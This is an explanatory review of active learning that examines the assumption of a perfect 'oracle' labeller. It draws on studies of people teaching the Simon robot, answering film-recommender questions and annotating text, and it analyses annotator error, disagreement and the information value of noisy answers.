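# How people react to the questions of active learning systems

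## What does active learning assume about the person who answers?

Active learning is a form of machine learning in which the system chooses the examples that a person should label. Ordinary supervised learning trains a model on examples that people have already labeled, such as a few thousand emails marked as spam or not spam. An active learning system starts with a handful of marked emails and chooses which one a person should mark next. Because some examples are more informative than others, a model trained on the informative ones should reach the same accuracy with fewer labels.

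Needing fewer labels can save a lot of work. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, cited an estimate that labeling speech word by word takes ten times as long as the recording, and that labeling every phoneme (individual speech sound) can take 400 times as long, or nearly seven hours for one minute of speech. Labeling the names of genes and diseases in biomedical text often requires a biologist with a doctorate.

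Active learning theory calls the person who supplies the labels the oracle, and assumes that the oracle answers every question correctly and at a fixed cost. Few researchers would defend this as a description of real people, but the field's standard methods and most of its reported gains rely on this assumption. Around 2010, researchers who study how people work with robots and software began to put real people in this role and record their reactions. How much those reactions matter depends on what the theory requires of the oracle.

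### How the system picks its questions

Active learning most commonly starts with a small labelled set and a large pool of unlabelled examples. The system trains a model on the labelled set, scores every example in the pool by some selection rule, and asks a person to label the top-scoring one. Researchers call this question a query. The system adds the newly labelled example to the training set, retrains the model, and repeats the cycle until the money runs out or the model is accurate enough.

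The simplest selection rule is uncertainty sampling, which picks the example whose label the model is least sure of. Its usual measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H(x) = −Σᵢ P(yᵢ | x) log P(yᵢ | x)

Here the yᵢ are the possible labels, and P(yᵢ | x) is the model's probability that example x has label yᵢ. Entropy is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly across the labels. For an email that the model rates 50 per cent likely to be spam, entropy is 1 bit (with logarithms to base 2). At 90 per cent it drops to 0.47 bits, and at 99 per cent to 0.08. With only two labels, the rule therefore picks the example whose probability is closest to one half.

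Settles compares random sampling with uncertainty sampling on 400 artificial points from two overlapping clusters. A classifier that learned from 30 random points put 70 per cent of the others in the right cluster, while one that learned from 30 points picked by uncertainty sampling got 90 per cent right. Most of the random points lay far from the boundary between the clusters, where a label does little to locate the boundary. The gap was smaller on a real text task, telling baseball messages from hockey messages, where uncertainty sampling reached 81 per cent and random sampling 73 per cent after 30 labels. Uncertainty sampling picks the example nearest the boundary, but that example may be unlike anything else in the pool, and it may be as hard for a person to label as it is for the model.

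A second rule, query by committee, trains several models on the same labels and picks the example on which they disagree most. Vote entropy, one measure of disagreement, is the formula above with each label's probability replaced by the share of models that vote for that label. Settles reports that committees of two or three models have worked well in practice. The rule is meant to shrink the version space, the set of hypotheses that still fit every label so far. Each answer eliminates the hypotheses that contradict it, so the best query is the one that eliminates the most whatever the answer is.

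Suppose a person labels seven photographs of fruit, arranged from least to most ripe, as "unripe" or "ripe". The labels switch at most once along the row, so there are eight possible labelings, from no ripe fruit to seven, and all eight are equally likely at the start. Asking about the fourth photograph splits them 4 to 4, so four remain after either answer. Asking about the second splits them 6 to 2, which leaves an average of 6 × 6/8 + 2 × 2/8 = 5, the same as asking about a photograph picked at random. If the eight hypotheses are treated as a committee, the vote entropy is also higher for the fourth photograph, at 1 bit compared with 0.81 for the second. If the system halves the set each time, three answers settle all seven labels.

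Repeated halving saves more questions as the target error rate gets smaller. Settles explains that, for this kind of task, ordinary learning needs on the order of 1/ε random labels to reach an error rate of ε, whereas repeated halving needs on the order of log(1/ε). For an error rate of one in a thousand, that is roughly ten questions instead of a thousand, ignoring constants.

All of this depends on the answers being right. Suppose that all seven fruits are ripe and the person mistakenly calls the fourth one unripe. The system immediately discards the true hypothesis. It then asks about the sixth photograph and the fifth, gets a correct answer each time, and concludes that the first four fruits are unripe. One mistake has produced four wrong labels out of seven. If the person had labelled the whole row, the mistake would have stood out as a single unripe fruit among ripe ones. Active learning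 saves labels by leaving out redundant questions, but those questions also help people catch mistakes. Most of the theoretical guarantees that Settles surveyed assume data without noise, although by 2009 some theorists had begun to prove weaker results for noisy data.

### What the word "oracle" assumes

The idealised answerer of the theory has five properties that a person may lack.

| Assumption | Where the evidence on it comes |
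|---|---|
| The person always answers. | Do people dislike being questioned by a learning system? |
| The person is right, or errs at random. | How reliably do people answer the questions a learner picks? |
| Every item costs the same to label. | Does letting the learner choose save people's time, or only labels? |
| The person does not change with time. | The sections on dislike and on reliability both bear on it. |
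| The person has nothing to add beyond the label. | What do people want to tell a learner besides labels? |

Researchers in the field noticed much of this themselves. Donmez and Carbonell (2008), in *Proactive learning*, described the standard oracle as infallible, indefatigable, individual and insensitive to costs. They designed a method that chooses both what to ask and which of several imperfect answerers to ask. Their list covers refusal, error and cost, and adds the assumption that there is only one person to ask. It omits the last two rows of the table. Someone who thinks of labelling as a purchase, with a price and an error rate, has little reason to consider what the answerer would like to say.

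Whether someone refuses to answer can change over time. People in earlier experiments declined difficult queries until they had seen enough examples to make up their minds. *Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany* analyzes learning from such people theoretically and finds that active learning still works, but is less efficient by an amount that depends on when the person decides. People's answers can also change for reasons unrelated to learning the task. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) lists priming as one human factor: the sequence of items someone has just seen, which the active learner determines, influences their judgment of the next.

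The assumption that errors are random matters because, if mistakes are independent, several people can label the same item and the majority will usually be right. For *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026), Totakura, Singh and colleagues hired workers through the freelance platform Upwork to sort 3,000 texts from each of three collections: news articles, consumer complaints and film plots. Nine or ten people labelled each collection. Their average accuracy was 74 per cent on the news, 79 per cent on the complaints and 57 per cent on the plots. All ten workers gave a wrong label on 89 of the news articles. Independent errors at the average rate would produce far fewer than one such article in 3,000.

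One of the 89 items reported that currency traders had turned pessimistic about the dollar. Nine workers labeled it business and one labeled it sports, but the label in the answer key was world news. Many readers would side with the nine. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, argue that the trouble in such cases starts with the assumption that each item has a single true label. They point out that work that allows for noisy annotators mostly keeps this assumption and treats every disagreement as noise, although some disagreements come from plausible readings of an ambiguous item or from differences in taste. If they are right, a model can be uncertain about an item because the item is ambiguous to everyone, and one more label will not settle it.

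### Evaluation with stored labels

By 2011, specialists were well aware of the gap between theory and practice. The survey *From Theories to Queries* (2011) describes "practical realities that violate the basic assumptions of earlier foundational work". The assumptions still went largely untested, mainly because of how the field runs its experiments.

The messages in the baseball and hockey experiment came from a public collection that already had labels, so nobody answered any questions. In experiments like this, the researcher hides the labels, lets the selection rule pick a message, and then reveals the stored label as though someone had just supplied it. A program that answers with stored labels is called a simulated oracle, and most reported gains from active learning came from experiments that used one.

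Researchers have a good reason to use stored labels instead of live people. Each selection rule picks different examples, so a fair comparison with live people would require new labelling for every rule. In *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning*, Margatina and Aletras (2023) calculate the size of what they call a modest experiment, with five selection rules, five datasets, five random starting points and ten rounds of learning. It would require training 1,250 models. With live people, it would also require 125 separate labelling projects, which no ordinary academic budget could cover.

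Stored labels have every property in the table by construction. They are always available and unaffected by fatigue, and each takes the same effort to obtain. Margatina and Aletras stress the last point because examples that are hard for a classifier are often hard for people too. A rule that selects uncertain examples may therefore select ones that take people longer to label, and an experiment that only counts labels cannot detect this.

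Margatina and Aletras also ask whether simulation makes active learning look better or worse than it is. It may look worse because the creators of public datasets often throw out items on which annotators disagreed, leaving data so uniform that random selection does nearly as well as active learning. When junk remains, uncertainty sampling keeps choosing it, while a real labelling team would notice and discard it. Active learning may also look better than it is, because experimenters usually start from a class-balanced sample, which nobody could draw without already knowing the labels. Margatina and Aletras lean towards the view that simulation understates the gains, but they present this as a hypothesis.

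Their arguments are almost entirely about the pool of examples. Replaying stored labels instead of asking a person distorts the result in both directions. Refusals, mistakes and slow answers would make the real gain smaller than the simulated one, but anything useful the person could say beyond the label would make it larger. Replay cannot show which effect is larger.

Studies that model imperfect answerers have mostly simulated them too. Totakura and colleagues describe the usual approaches. Some researchers train a second classifier on part of the data and treat its mistakes as human mistakes. Others divide the data into clusters and assume that each simulated annotator is perfect on one cluster and wrong at a fixed rate elsewhere. When Totakura and colleagues replaced their workers with ten classifiers on the news articles, the accuracy of most methods stayed flat or fell, and the best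 of them ended about a percentage point lower than with human labels. The gap is modest and comes from three runs on one dataset, but it is to be expected because the ten classifiers had learned from the same 500 examples as the model they were labelling for, so their labels gave it little new information.

Even in this study, the workers labelled all 3,000 texts in advance, and the program looked up their labels afterwards. It dropped any item that a worker had left blank. The researchers assigned each worker's labels a price from 1 to 10 by rank of accuracy, so the experiment did not measure effort. The study shows how often people are wrong when they sort texts from a list, but not how they respond to a learner that asks them one hard question after another.

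*Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (2025) surveyed people who work on language processing. Uncertainty about whether active learning reduces costs was still among their main obstacles to adopting it, as it had been in a similar survey more than 15 years earlier.

### Paid annotators and end users

The person who fills the role of the theory's oracle may be a paid annotator or an end user. A paid annotator labels text or images for hours as a job. An end user teaches a system something for their own purposes, such as showing a household robot what counts as a tidy table or rating films so that a website will recommend better ones. When Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues (2014) objected in *Power to the People* that users are people, not oracles, they meant end users.

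Active learning's assumptions run into different problems with annotators and end users. An employer who doubts an annotator's answer can pay three more people to label the same item, but nobody else can say which films a particular viewer likes. Annotators are paid for their time, while end users can stop whenever they lose patience. End users also watch the system as it learns. Amershi and colleagues describe Crayons, a program that learns to separate an object in a picture from its background while the user paints over samples of each. The user sees the program's new attempt after every stroke. Most users said they looked for the parts it had got wrong, so they were choosing the next example themselves, which active learning leaves to the machine.

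Paid annotators fit the theory better than end users do, though not perfectly. The Upwork workers had 30 days, a file of texts, a fixed list of categories and no learner interrupting them, yet they left between 3 and 8 per cent of the items blank. The user studies that made researchers doubt the oracle assumption mostly looked at end users teaching a robot or a recommender. The people who supply judgments for reward models, which developers train to score another system's behaviour, are typically hired for the work, like the Upwork workers.

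## Do people dislike being questioned by a learning system?

Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, had 24 people each teach four concepts to Simon, a humanoid robot, and told them that they were free to ignore its questions. On average, people rated both their enjoyment and their understanding of what the robot had learned higher when it asked questions constantly than when it asked none, though the researchers had suspected the opposite. Despite these ratings, Amershi and colleagues cited the study in 2014 as evidence that people find constant questions annoying.

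### Teaching Simon

People taught Simon, a robot, using 24 paper cutouts in four colours, three shapes and two sizes. They placed one cutout above another and said "this is a house" or "this is not a house". They could also test Simon by asking "is this a house?". A house was any pink triangle on top of any square. Size and the colour of the square didn't matter, so the concept depended on three of the six features. The snowman, the alien and the ice cream also depended on three features each. People taught each concept until they were satisfied or thought that Simon had stopped making progress.

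Simon chose its questions using query by committee, where the committee was the set of hypotheses that best fit the labels so far. It asked aloud for a change to the pair of cutouts on the table, such as replacing the bottom piece with a large pink circle. The researchers let Simon ask for only one replacement at a time to keep these requests simple. When no useful pair was one replacement away, it asked for two in a row, and the pair in between was sometimes one it could already classify.

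Each person taught Simon in four modes. With no queries, Simon learned only from what the person chose to show it. With constant queries, it asked for a particular example after every label. With conditional queries, it asked only when the person's last example had taught it nothing or when few useful examples remained. With invited queries, it kept quiet until the person said "Simon, do you have any questions?". The exact trigger for conditional queries is uncertain, because the 2010 paper gives it as one uninformative label, while Cakmak's doctoral thesis, *Guided Teaching Interactions with Robots* (2012), gives it as two in a row.

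An experimenter listened and pressed a button for each sentence, and asked people to move the cutouts when the camera misread them. People didn't have to deal with a robot that misheard them, which may have made its questions easier to tolerate than they would be at home.

### What the 24 people reported

People rated their control over the learning right after each session. They gave the other ratings at the end, when they could compare all four modes. Cakmak's thesis gives the averages.

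| | No queries | Constant queries | Conditional queries | Invited queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control (1 = person, 7 = robot) | 2.50 | 4.46 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| Difficulty (7 = hardest) | 2.92 | 2.17 | 3.00 | 2.88 |
| Clear idea of what Simon knew (7 = clearest) | 4.08 | 5.08 | 5.17 | 5.17 |
| Simon's intelligence (7 = highest) | 4.08 | 5.54 | 5.12 | 5.75 |
| Enjoyment (7 = highest) | 4.92 | 5.46 | 5.46 | 6.04 |
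| People who taught the concept exactly | 6 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 23 of 24 | 20 of 24 |

In every mode where the robot, Simon, asked questions, people enjoyed the interaction more, thought Simon was more intelligent and felt they had a clearer idea of what it had learned than when it was silent. They rated the mode with constant questions the easiest. One person found the constant questions "really easy because I didn't have to think", while another called the sessions without questions "very dull".

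Some of these differences are weakly supported. Constant queries raised enjoyment by about half a point, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (t = 2.01, when paired ratings from 24 people need about 2.07). Invited queries raised it by more than a point, which was clearly significant. The thesis lists that result under conditional queries, but two columns of its table seem to be swapped, since the averages and the 2010 paper both point to invited queries. For difficulty, the test across all four modes found no significant difference, but a direct comparison between constant queries and no queries did.

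Constant queries did worst on control. The average was 4.46, close to the midpoint of 4, which stood for equal control, so people did not feel that Simon had taken over completely. But they felt significantly less in charge than in any other mode. Several described having a marginal part in the lesson. One wrote that the questions "made me feel unnecessary", and another complained of having "turned my brain off". Someone else had counted much the same experience, not having to think, as an advantage.

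Cakmak and colleagues also made people choose between conditional and invited queries. Eight of the 24 preferred conditional queries, which they said took less effort and felt more balanced. The other sixteen preferred to decide for themselves when Simon could ask. Cakmak and colleagues concluded that people want a robot to show initiative but also want to control it, and that the best arrangement probably differs between users. The comments make it clear that people differed, but the majority for invited queries is weaker evidence of a general preference. If people had no preference and chose at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about 15 per cent of the time. Nobody had to choose between constant queries and the other two modes, so the study didn't directly test whether people would reject the constant queries that supposedly annoyed them.

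The ratings are subjective, but the researchers also checked how well people understood the robot's progress by asking them, after each session, what percentage of future objects Simon would identify correctly. Without queries, people guessed 88 per cent on average, while Simon's actual score was 78 (on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms). With constant queries, they guessed 95 per cent when the score was 100. Overestimating is the more harmful mistake because it leads a teacher to stop too early. This probably helps to explain why, without queries, only six people taught the house exactly.

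### The order of the sessions and the choice of concepts

Two features of the design weaken the comparison between modes. Everyone taught without queries first, so people had already spent a session getting used to the robot, the cutouts and the permitted sentences before Simon asked any questions. Any benefit from that practice would look like a benefit of queries. The experimenter also announced between the first and second sessions that Simon could now request examples, which may have led people to expect an improvement.

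Cakmak and colleagues used all six possible orders of the three modes with queries equally often, so practice cannot explain why people enjoyed invited queries more than constant ones.

The concepts could explain this result, though. Every person taught the house without queries, the snowman with constant queries, the alien with conditional queries and the ice cream with invited queries. The researchers had tried to make the concepts equally hard, but they found from the comments that many people had rated ease by how intuitive the concept was to them. The final choice between conditional and invited queries made this worse, because the options on the form were "ALIEN" and "ICE CREAM", so someone might have chosen the ice cream because it felt more natural to build, whatever they thought of the queries.

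The gap in teaching success is harder to attribute to either flaw. The number of people who taught the concept exactly rose from 6 to at least 20 in every mode with queries, on concepts of the same formal complexity. Practice may explain part of the gap, but it would have to work remarkably fast to explain all of it. Practice or a likeable concept could produce the differences in enjoyment, which are about half a point to one point on a seven-point scale.

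The sessions were also short. Constant queries amounted to an average of 6.46 questions in about five and a half minutes. In her thesis, Cakmak suggests that a robot can probably ask one to two dozen questions in a single interaction before they become a burden, while a paid annotator may label hundreds of items. The people in her study fell well short of both figures. They rated a first meeting with a talking robot, so we cannot infer from their ratings how they would feel on the hundredth question or after a week of questions.

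### How many questions people answered

Because people could ignore Simon's queries, the study could measure compliance, the share of a learner's queries that the person answers. A study with a simulated oracle cannot measure this. Cakmak and colleagues knew of no earlier work on compliance. They counted a query as answered if the person labelled the requested pair on the next turn.

People answered 79 per cent of the robot's constant queries, 69 per cent of its conditional queries and 66 per cent of the queries they invited, although the researchers had expected them to be more willing to answer when the robot asked less often. It is odd that people left about a third of the questions they had asked for unanswered.

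Much of the difference in compliance between constant and conditional queries comes from questions that could teach Simon nothing, most of which people declined. These made up about 7 per cent of constant queries and 26 per cent of conditional ones. Conditional queries came late, when few useful pairs remained, and Simon often had to ask for an intermediate pair before it could ask for a useful one. When a question could teach Simon something, people complied with about 84 per cent of constant queries and 87 per cent of conditional ones. Cakmak reports no such breakdown for invited queries.

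People were good at spotting pointless questions. Some did it by building the pair that Simon had asked for and testing the robot on it, which showed that it could already answer correctly. The researchers counted this as a refusal because the person had given no label, so the compliance figures understate how much people cooperated with the robot.

In a study by Cakmak and colleagues, people turned down roughly one useful query in seven. The researchers suggest that people who have led the lesson from the start may be reluctant to hand over control, and that even a useful question can seem out of place if it interrupts their plan. They recommend that a learner avoid uninformative questions, because these may weaken people's trust in its other questions, and establish early who is leading. The study did not test either recommendation. Its firmest result on this point is that people who were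 free to refuse questions did so between a fifth and a third of the time.

### The pilot study

The same researchers, Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz, had already run a smaller experiment in which Simon could not speak (*Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, 2010). Nine people taught it four concepts. With seven of the teachers, Simon made a query after each label by pointing at the piece to replace, looking towards a group of cutouts and lighting its ears in the requested colour. The other two taught a robot that made no queries.

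Five of the seven did not realise that these gestures were questions. One interpretation was that Simon's ears turned red when it was angry. The robots taught by these five reached 71 per cent accuracy after 32 minutes, while those taught by the two people who got no queries reached 80 per cent after 25 minutes. The researchers suggest that the two without queries worked through the possibilities systematically, and that the confusing gestures discouraged the others from doing so. The theory of active learning does not account for people failing to recognise a question.

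The two people who did understand the queries reached 94 per cent in 20 minutes, and both wanted more say in the lesson. One followed every request and taught all four concepts perfectly. He was glad to leave the bookkeeping to Simon, but he became sceptical when the questions stopped and tested the robot repeatedly. The other thought Simon's questions were inefficient because they changed only one piece at a time. He said he felt like disobeying and sometimes gave in out of "pity". The two people whose robot never asked anything were also dissatisfied. They wished it could ask questions, or that they could ask it what it did not understand.

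The man who wanted to change both pieces had a point, as the later version of the task shows. That version had six features, each of which may or may not matter, so when a person starts with a small pink triangle on a small green square and calls it a house, 2⁶ = 64 hypotheses fit the example. Each query can halve that number, so Simon needs six queries to reach a single hypothesis, or seven examples in all. A teacher who knows the concept needs only five examples. The second can be a large pink triangle on a large yellow square, which changes all three irrelevant features at once and leaves 2³ = 8 hypotheses. Three counterexamples, each with one relevant feature wrong, then rule out all but one. For n features of which r matter, Cakmak's thesis puts the robot's total at n + 1 and the best teacher's at r + 2, whenever r + 2 is smaller.

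People have knowledge that goes unused if a learner chooses every example itself, so pride is not their only reason to want more control. But few people teach this knowledge well. In the study of 24 people, the six who taught the house exactly without queries needed about 11 examples on average, while those who got constant queries needed about 8.

Chao and colleagues made modest claims for their pilot and said that none of its results were statistically significant. Cakmak goes further in her thesis, writing that the experiment demonstrates that a learner constantly asking questions is undesirable, and that it can annoy people. The evidence came from two people who understood that they were being questioned, one of whom was happy to let the robot lead for most of the lesson.

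### Questions about films

The other study that Amershi and colleagues cite involved no robot and has very little about feelings. In *Simultaneous Learning and Covering with Adversarial Noise*, Guillory and Bilmes (2011) mainly studied the mathematical problem of how to learn what someone wants and recommend it in as few steps as possible when some of the answers may be misleading. To test their method, they built three versions of a website that recommended films and television programmes from about 11,000 titles in Netflix's streaming catalogue. Each version asked questions such as whether the user wanted a comedy, something from the 1990s, or a film with Tom Hanks.

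The simplest site removed a title as soon as one answer ruled it out. A more cautious site waited for two such answers, which protects the right film against a single careless reply but takes more questions. The most elaborate site also allowed for two contradictions, but it treated related genres as near misses and often recommended a few titles before asking more questions. Users tried all three sites in random order and submitted 59 survey responses.

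| Statement (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree) | Simplest site | Cautious site | Elaborate site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful for finding things to watch | 3.86 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Questions were easy to answer | 4.14 | 4.00 | 4.05 |
| Recommendations matched the answers | 3.95 | 3.58 | 3.21 |
| Asked the right number of questions | 3.44 | 2.83 | 2.90 |

Several users complained that the cautious site asked too many questions, and one said that its questions were too much like earlier ones. The elaborate site scored almost as badly on the number of questions, but its users did not think that it asked too many. More of them complained that poor or unexpected recommendations came too soon. Some did not notice that they could click for further questions, and changing the page halfway through the study had little effect. A low score on that line of the table can therefore mean too many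 questions or too few.

All three sites questioned their users, so Guillory and Bilmes could not measure whether people would have preferred recommendations without questions. The simplest site was the favourite, with 45 of the 59 users rating it at least as useful as the others. It only asked questions until it had a title to recommend. It also trusted every answer, so people did not have to confirm what they had already said. Checking answers makes a learner more robust, but also made it more tedious in this study.

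Several users wanted to be able to answer "Maybe". This is a problem for a learner that assumes perfect answers and judges each question by its least helpful answer. If "Maybe" is always allowed and rules out nothing, the least helpful answer to every question gives the learner no information, so it has no basis for choosing between questions. Guillory and Bilmes point out that their method could treat "Maybe" as noise. But it may be the most accurate answer a person can give, since people often do not know what they want to watch.

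### "Users are people, not oracles"

Amershi and colleagues discuss the robot study and the film sites together under the heading "Users Are People, Not Oracles". Some claims in their article go further than the data, even though one of its four writers, Cakmak, led the robot study.

People reportedly perceived Simon's constant stream of questions as "imbalanced and annoying". "Imbalanced" is well supported, because people felt significantly less in control with constant queries than in any other mode. "Annoying" comes from one of the comments Cakmak and colleagues published, but on average people enjoyed constant queries slightly more than teaching without any queries.

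They also wrote that the stream of questions worsened people's mental model of how the robot learned, based on the comments about a switched-off brain and losing track of the lesson. But when the researchers asked people directly how clear their mental model was, the average was a point higher with constant queries than with none, and almost the same as with conditional or invited queries. People's estimates of Simon's accuracy were also closer to the truth. Some people did stop keeping track, and there is another example in the pilot. For the group as a whole, though, the questions seem to have made people's mental model clearer, probably because each one showed them something that Simon did not yet know.

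Later in the article, they say that people preferred conditional and invited queries to constant ones, and found them more balanced, more enjoyable and less frustrating. The ratings support most of this for invited queries. But conditional queries had the same average enjoyment rating as constant queries, 5.46, and a higher difficulty rating. In the published comments, the word "frustrating" appears as a complaint about conditional queries. People had trouble telling when Simon would ask and whether it had learned enough.

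Several users of one of Guillory and Bilmes's three film sites objected to the number of questions. The study did not measure control or mental models, although Amershi and colleagues wrote that it had found something similar. Their article also says the sites were built "for Netflix", but the researchers built them independently, using Netflix's catalogue.

Amershi and colleagues' conclusion is more careful than the summary before it. They say that users are "not necessarily willing to be simple oracles", and the compliance figures support this. The people who taught Simon refused questions, judged whether they were worth answering, and sometimes resented their role in the lesson. They could have done all of this without disliking being asked.

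### Later studies

Later researchers have mostly assumed that the learner will ask questions and varied how it asks them. Cakmak and Thomaz compared different kinds of question in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, and *Teacher-Aware Active Robot Learning* tested questions in an order meant to reduce the teacher's workload.

One way to give people a better sense of their role is to show them the model's predictions and the reasons for them. *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (2020) compared three arrangements for people who label data. In ordinary active learning they saw only the example, in the second arrangement they also saw the model's prediction, and in the third they also saw which features had most influenced that prediction. Explanations helped people judge how far to trust the model and prompted them to give richer feedback. But people's judgments also tended to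 drift towards the model's, and they had more to read and think about. How people responded to the explanations depended on their knowledge of the task, their experience with AI and their "need for cognition", a psychologists' term for how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. A trait like that may also explain why one person was glad not to have to think while another felt unnecessary, though Cakmak and colleagues did not measure it.

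This study is also closer to annotation work, where labelling is the whole job. *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023), a thesis that includes the same experiment, lists problems that annotators face under active learning, including that correct labels become harder to give as the model learns. That difficulty can make questions unpleasant. It barely arose with Simon, because anyone who knew that a house was a pink triangle on a square could answer every question the robot asked, though some were pointless.

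Two experiments from 2026 look at the wording and timing of questions. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) studies a robot that learns what people want by asking them to compare ways of doing a task. Some participants first get a plain-language explanation that names the feature the robot is unsure about. The researchers predicted that this would make the questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer, and make people feel better able to express what the robot needs to learn. All three predictions address complaints that Simon's teachers made, especially about questions that seemed to come at random.

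*ProCompNav* (2026) describes a robot that searches a room for an object someone has described ambiguously. The robot asks questions to find the right object and does not learn a lasting concept from the answers. In one of the paper's user studies, participants choose whether it feels more comfortable to get three yes/no questions in a row after a long wait or at regular intervals after a short one. Their choice doesn't show whether they would rather not be asked at all.

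## How reliably do people answer the questions a learner picks?

In 1992 Lang and Baum tried to teach a neural network to read handwritten digits by having it make up its own images and ask people which digit each one showed. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997) report in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* that a typical image was a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and that the attempt failed because people's answers were so inconsistent.

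Learning by queries had worked when a program gave the answers. Baum and Lang had earlier tested it on artificial networks, whose correct output a computer could calculate for any input. It succeeded on the larger networks, where ordinary training got stuck after 150 hours of computing with a tenth of the training examples still wrong. Such a program classifies a blur between two digits as easily as a clean digit, but people have no rule for what to call the blur.

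The method produced the blurs because a learner that can invent images can make one that lies on the boundary between two classes. Angluin and colleagues add that, according to cognitive psychology, people are usually inconsistent about exactly where a concept ends.

Settles explains that methods which select from real examples partly solve this problem, because a real image came from someone who meant to write a particular digit. Some ambiguity remains, since some people write 5s that look like 7s. A model can be uncertain about a real example because its training data contained nothing similar. For instance, a model trained on American handwriting may be uncertain about a 7 with a bar through it, which many people would read at once. The example may also be ambiguous, in which case a person will struggle too. Uncertainty sampling does not distinguish between these two cases.

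Angluin and colleagues responded to the failure by analysing two kinds of imperfect answerer: one that sometimes says "I don't know" but is never wrong, and one that always answers but is sometimes wrong. If a learner can efficiently learn a class of concepts from the second kind, it can also do so from the first, by replacing each "I don't know" with a guess. For some concepts, though, the learner has to ask the second kind vastly more questions. This supports letting people decline to answer, as the film-site users who wanted a "Maybe" button had asked. The proofs also assume that the learner can propose a complete theory of the concept and always get a correct counterexample if the theory is wrong, which would be hard for a person to provide.

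An "I don't know" button also relies on people noticing when they don't know. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* cites evidence that unskilled annotators make more mistakes and either fail to realise it or misreport how confident they are.

### What a doubtful answer is worth

Suppose that a label can be positive or negative. The model gives the positive label a probability p, and the person gives the wrong label with probability e, whichever label is right. The chance that the person answers "positive" is then

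q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

and the information that the answer carries about the true label, in bits, is

I = H(q) − H(e)

where H(x) is the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities x and 1 − x. H(q) measures how unpredictable the answer is. Some of that unpredictability comes from the person's mistakes and says nothing about the example, so the formula subtracts it.

| Model's probability for the positive label | Person never errs | Person errs 5% of the time | Person errs 30% of the time |
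|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 bits | 0.71 bits | 0.12 bits |
| 0.8 | 0.72 bits | 0.49 bits | 0.08 bits |

In every column, an answer about the example at 0.5 carries more information than one about the example at 0.8. A uniform error rate makes every answer less informative but doesn't change which question is best. The ranking changes only if people make more mistakes on the examples the model is uncertain about. If they err 30 per cent of the time on the example at 0.5 and 5 per cent of the time on the one at 0.8, the answers carry 0.12 and 0.49 bits, so uncertainty sampling picks the question that yields about a quarter as much information. If the error rate on the example at 0.8 stays at 5 per cent, the example at 0.5 remains the better choice until people get it wrong about 11 per cent of the time.

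Asking more people about the same example recovers only part of the information lost to errors. Three independent answers with a 30 per cent error rate together carry about 0.31 bits, less than one answer to the easier question. They carry even less if the mistakes are not independent, as on the news articles that all ten Upwork workers got wrong.

The formula measures only the information an answer gives about the labeled example. The learner also uses the answer to place the boundary that classifies all the other examples, and a label near the boundary may help with that more than its number of bits suggests. So the calculation shows how uncertainty sampling could go wrong, but whether it does depends on how much more often people err on the examples it selects.

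### Do people err more on the selected examples?

Hachey, Alex and Becker (2005), in *Investigating the Effects of Selective Sampling on the Annotation Task*, measured this with two doctoral students in astrophysics. Both students marked the names of telescopes, celestial objects, types of object and spectral features in the same 1,000 randomly chosen sentences from abstracts of astronomy papers. The researchers then ranked the sentences by how strongly a committee of two models disagreed about them, which is the order in which query by committee would have asked for them.

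The students agreed least on the sentences at the top of the ranking. Across individual sentences, however, their agreement was only weakly related to committee disagreement, with correlations between −0.09 and −0.15 depending on how committee disagreement was measured. Committee disagreement therefore accounted for at most about 2 per cent of the variation in the students' agreement. In the whole set, 95 per cent of the students' disagreements were about whether a phrase counted as a name or where it began and ended, as were 97 per cent in the top 100 sentences. Few were about the type of name, such as telescope or galaxy.

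In a separate experiment, the same students labelled batches of 50 sentences that the committee had chosen. The resulting model needed about 24,000 words to reach an accuracy that took 39,000 words with random sentences, a saving of 38.5 per cent. Choosing the sentences therefore still helped, even though they were harder to label. But the students were specialists working on material from their own field, and people who know less might lose more accuracy on the selected sentences.

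The students read the 1,000 sentences in random order, so the ranking shows which ones were hard but not how getting only hard ones affects someone. People also spend longer on selected examples. In *dopanim* (2024), a collection of pictures of lookalike animals, they spent almost a second more on each image that uncertainty sampling picked.

### Error, disagreement and changed answers

The astronomy students' labels also show that low agreement between two people doesn't measure how often either one is wrong. The two students' labels matched each other with an F1 of 85.5. After the students settled their differences with a senior astronomer and a computational linguist, the agreed labels matched the original ones with an F1 of 91.9. If the agreed labels are right, each student was closer to the truth than to the other student, as one would expect when two people make different mistakes.

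Reliability also depends on how it is measured. The students agreed on 97 per cent of individual words, largely because most words in an abstract are obviously not names. In an overview of how researchers measure agreement between annotators, James (2026) writes that this kind of imbalance between labels influences the estimates, as do missing answers. Two people who each mark 5 per cent of emails as spam at random will agree on more than 90 per cent of them. Label imbalance complicates comparisons between selected and random examples, since selection changes the mix of labels. In the astronomy abstracts, the most common kind of name made up 44 per cent of the agreed names in the whole set but only 32 per cent in the 100 sentences on which the committee disagreed most.

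Measuring error rates requires knowing the correct answers, and researchers often don't. The Upwork workers' accuracy, for example, was measured against an answer key that is questionable in places. Other researchers treat the majority's answer as correct, which hides any mistake that most people make.

People also sometimes change their answers when asked the same question again. *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) cites a study by Scholer and colleagues of people who judge whether documents are relevant to a search. When judges saw a near-identical copy of a document they had already judged for the same topic, they gave it a different label 15 to 24 per cent of the time. In some of the collections, this became more likely as the time between the two copies increased. *Consistency is Key* (2023) also found that people changed their answers on four language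 tasks, and its review of the field found that researchers rarely report how consistent annotators are with themselves.

These changes give a rough minimum for the error rate. If there were only two labels and each slip was independent, a person who changed their answer 15 to 24 per cent of the time would be wrong at least 8 to 14 per cent of the time. In the calculation above, the uncertain example stopped being the better choice at an error rate of 11 per cent, which is within this range. The true rate could be higher, because asking a question twice does not reveal a mistake that the person makes both times.

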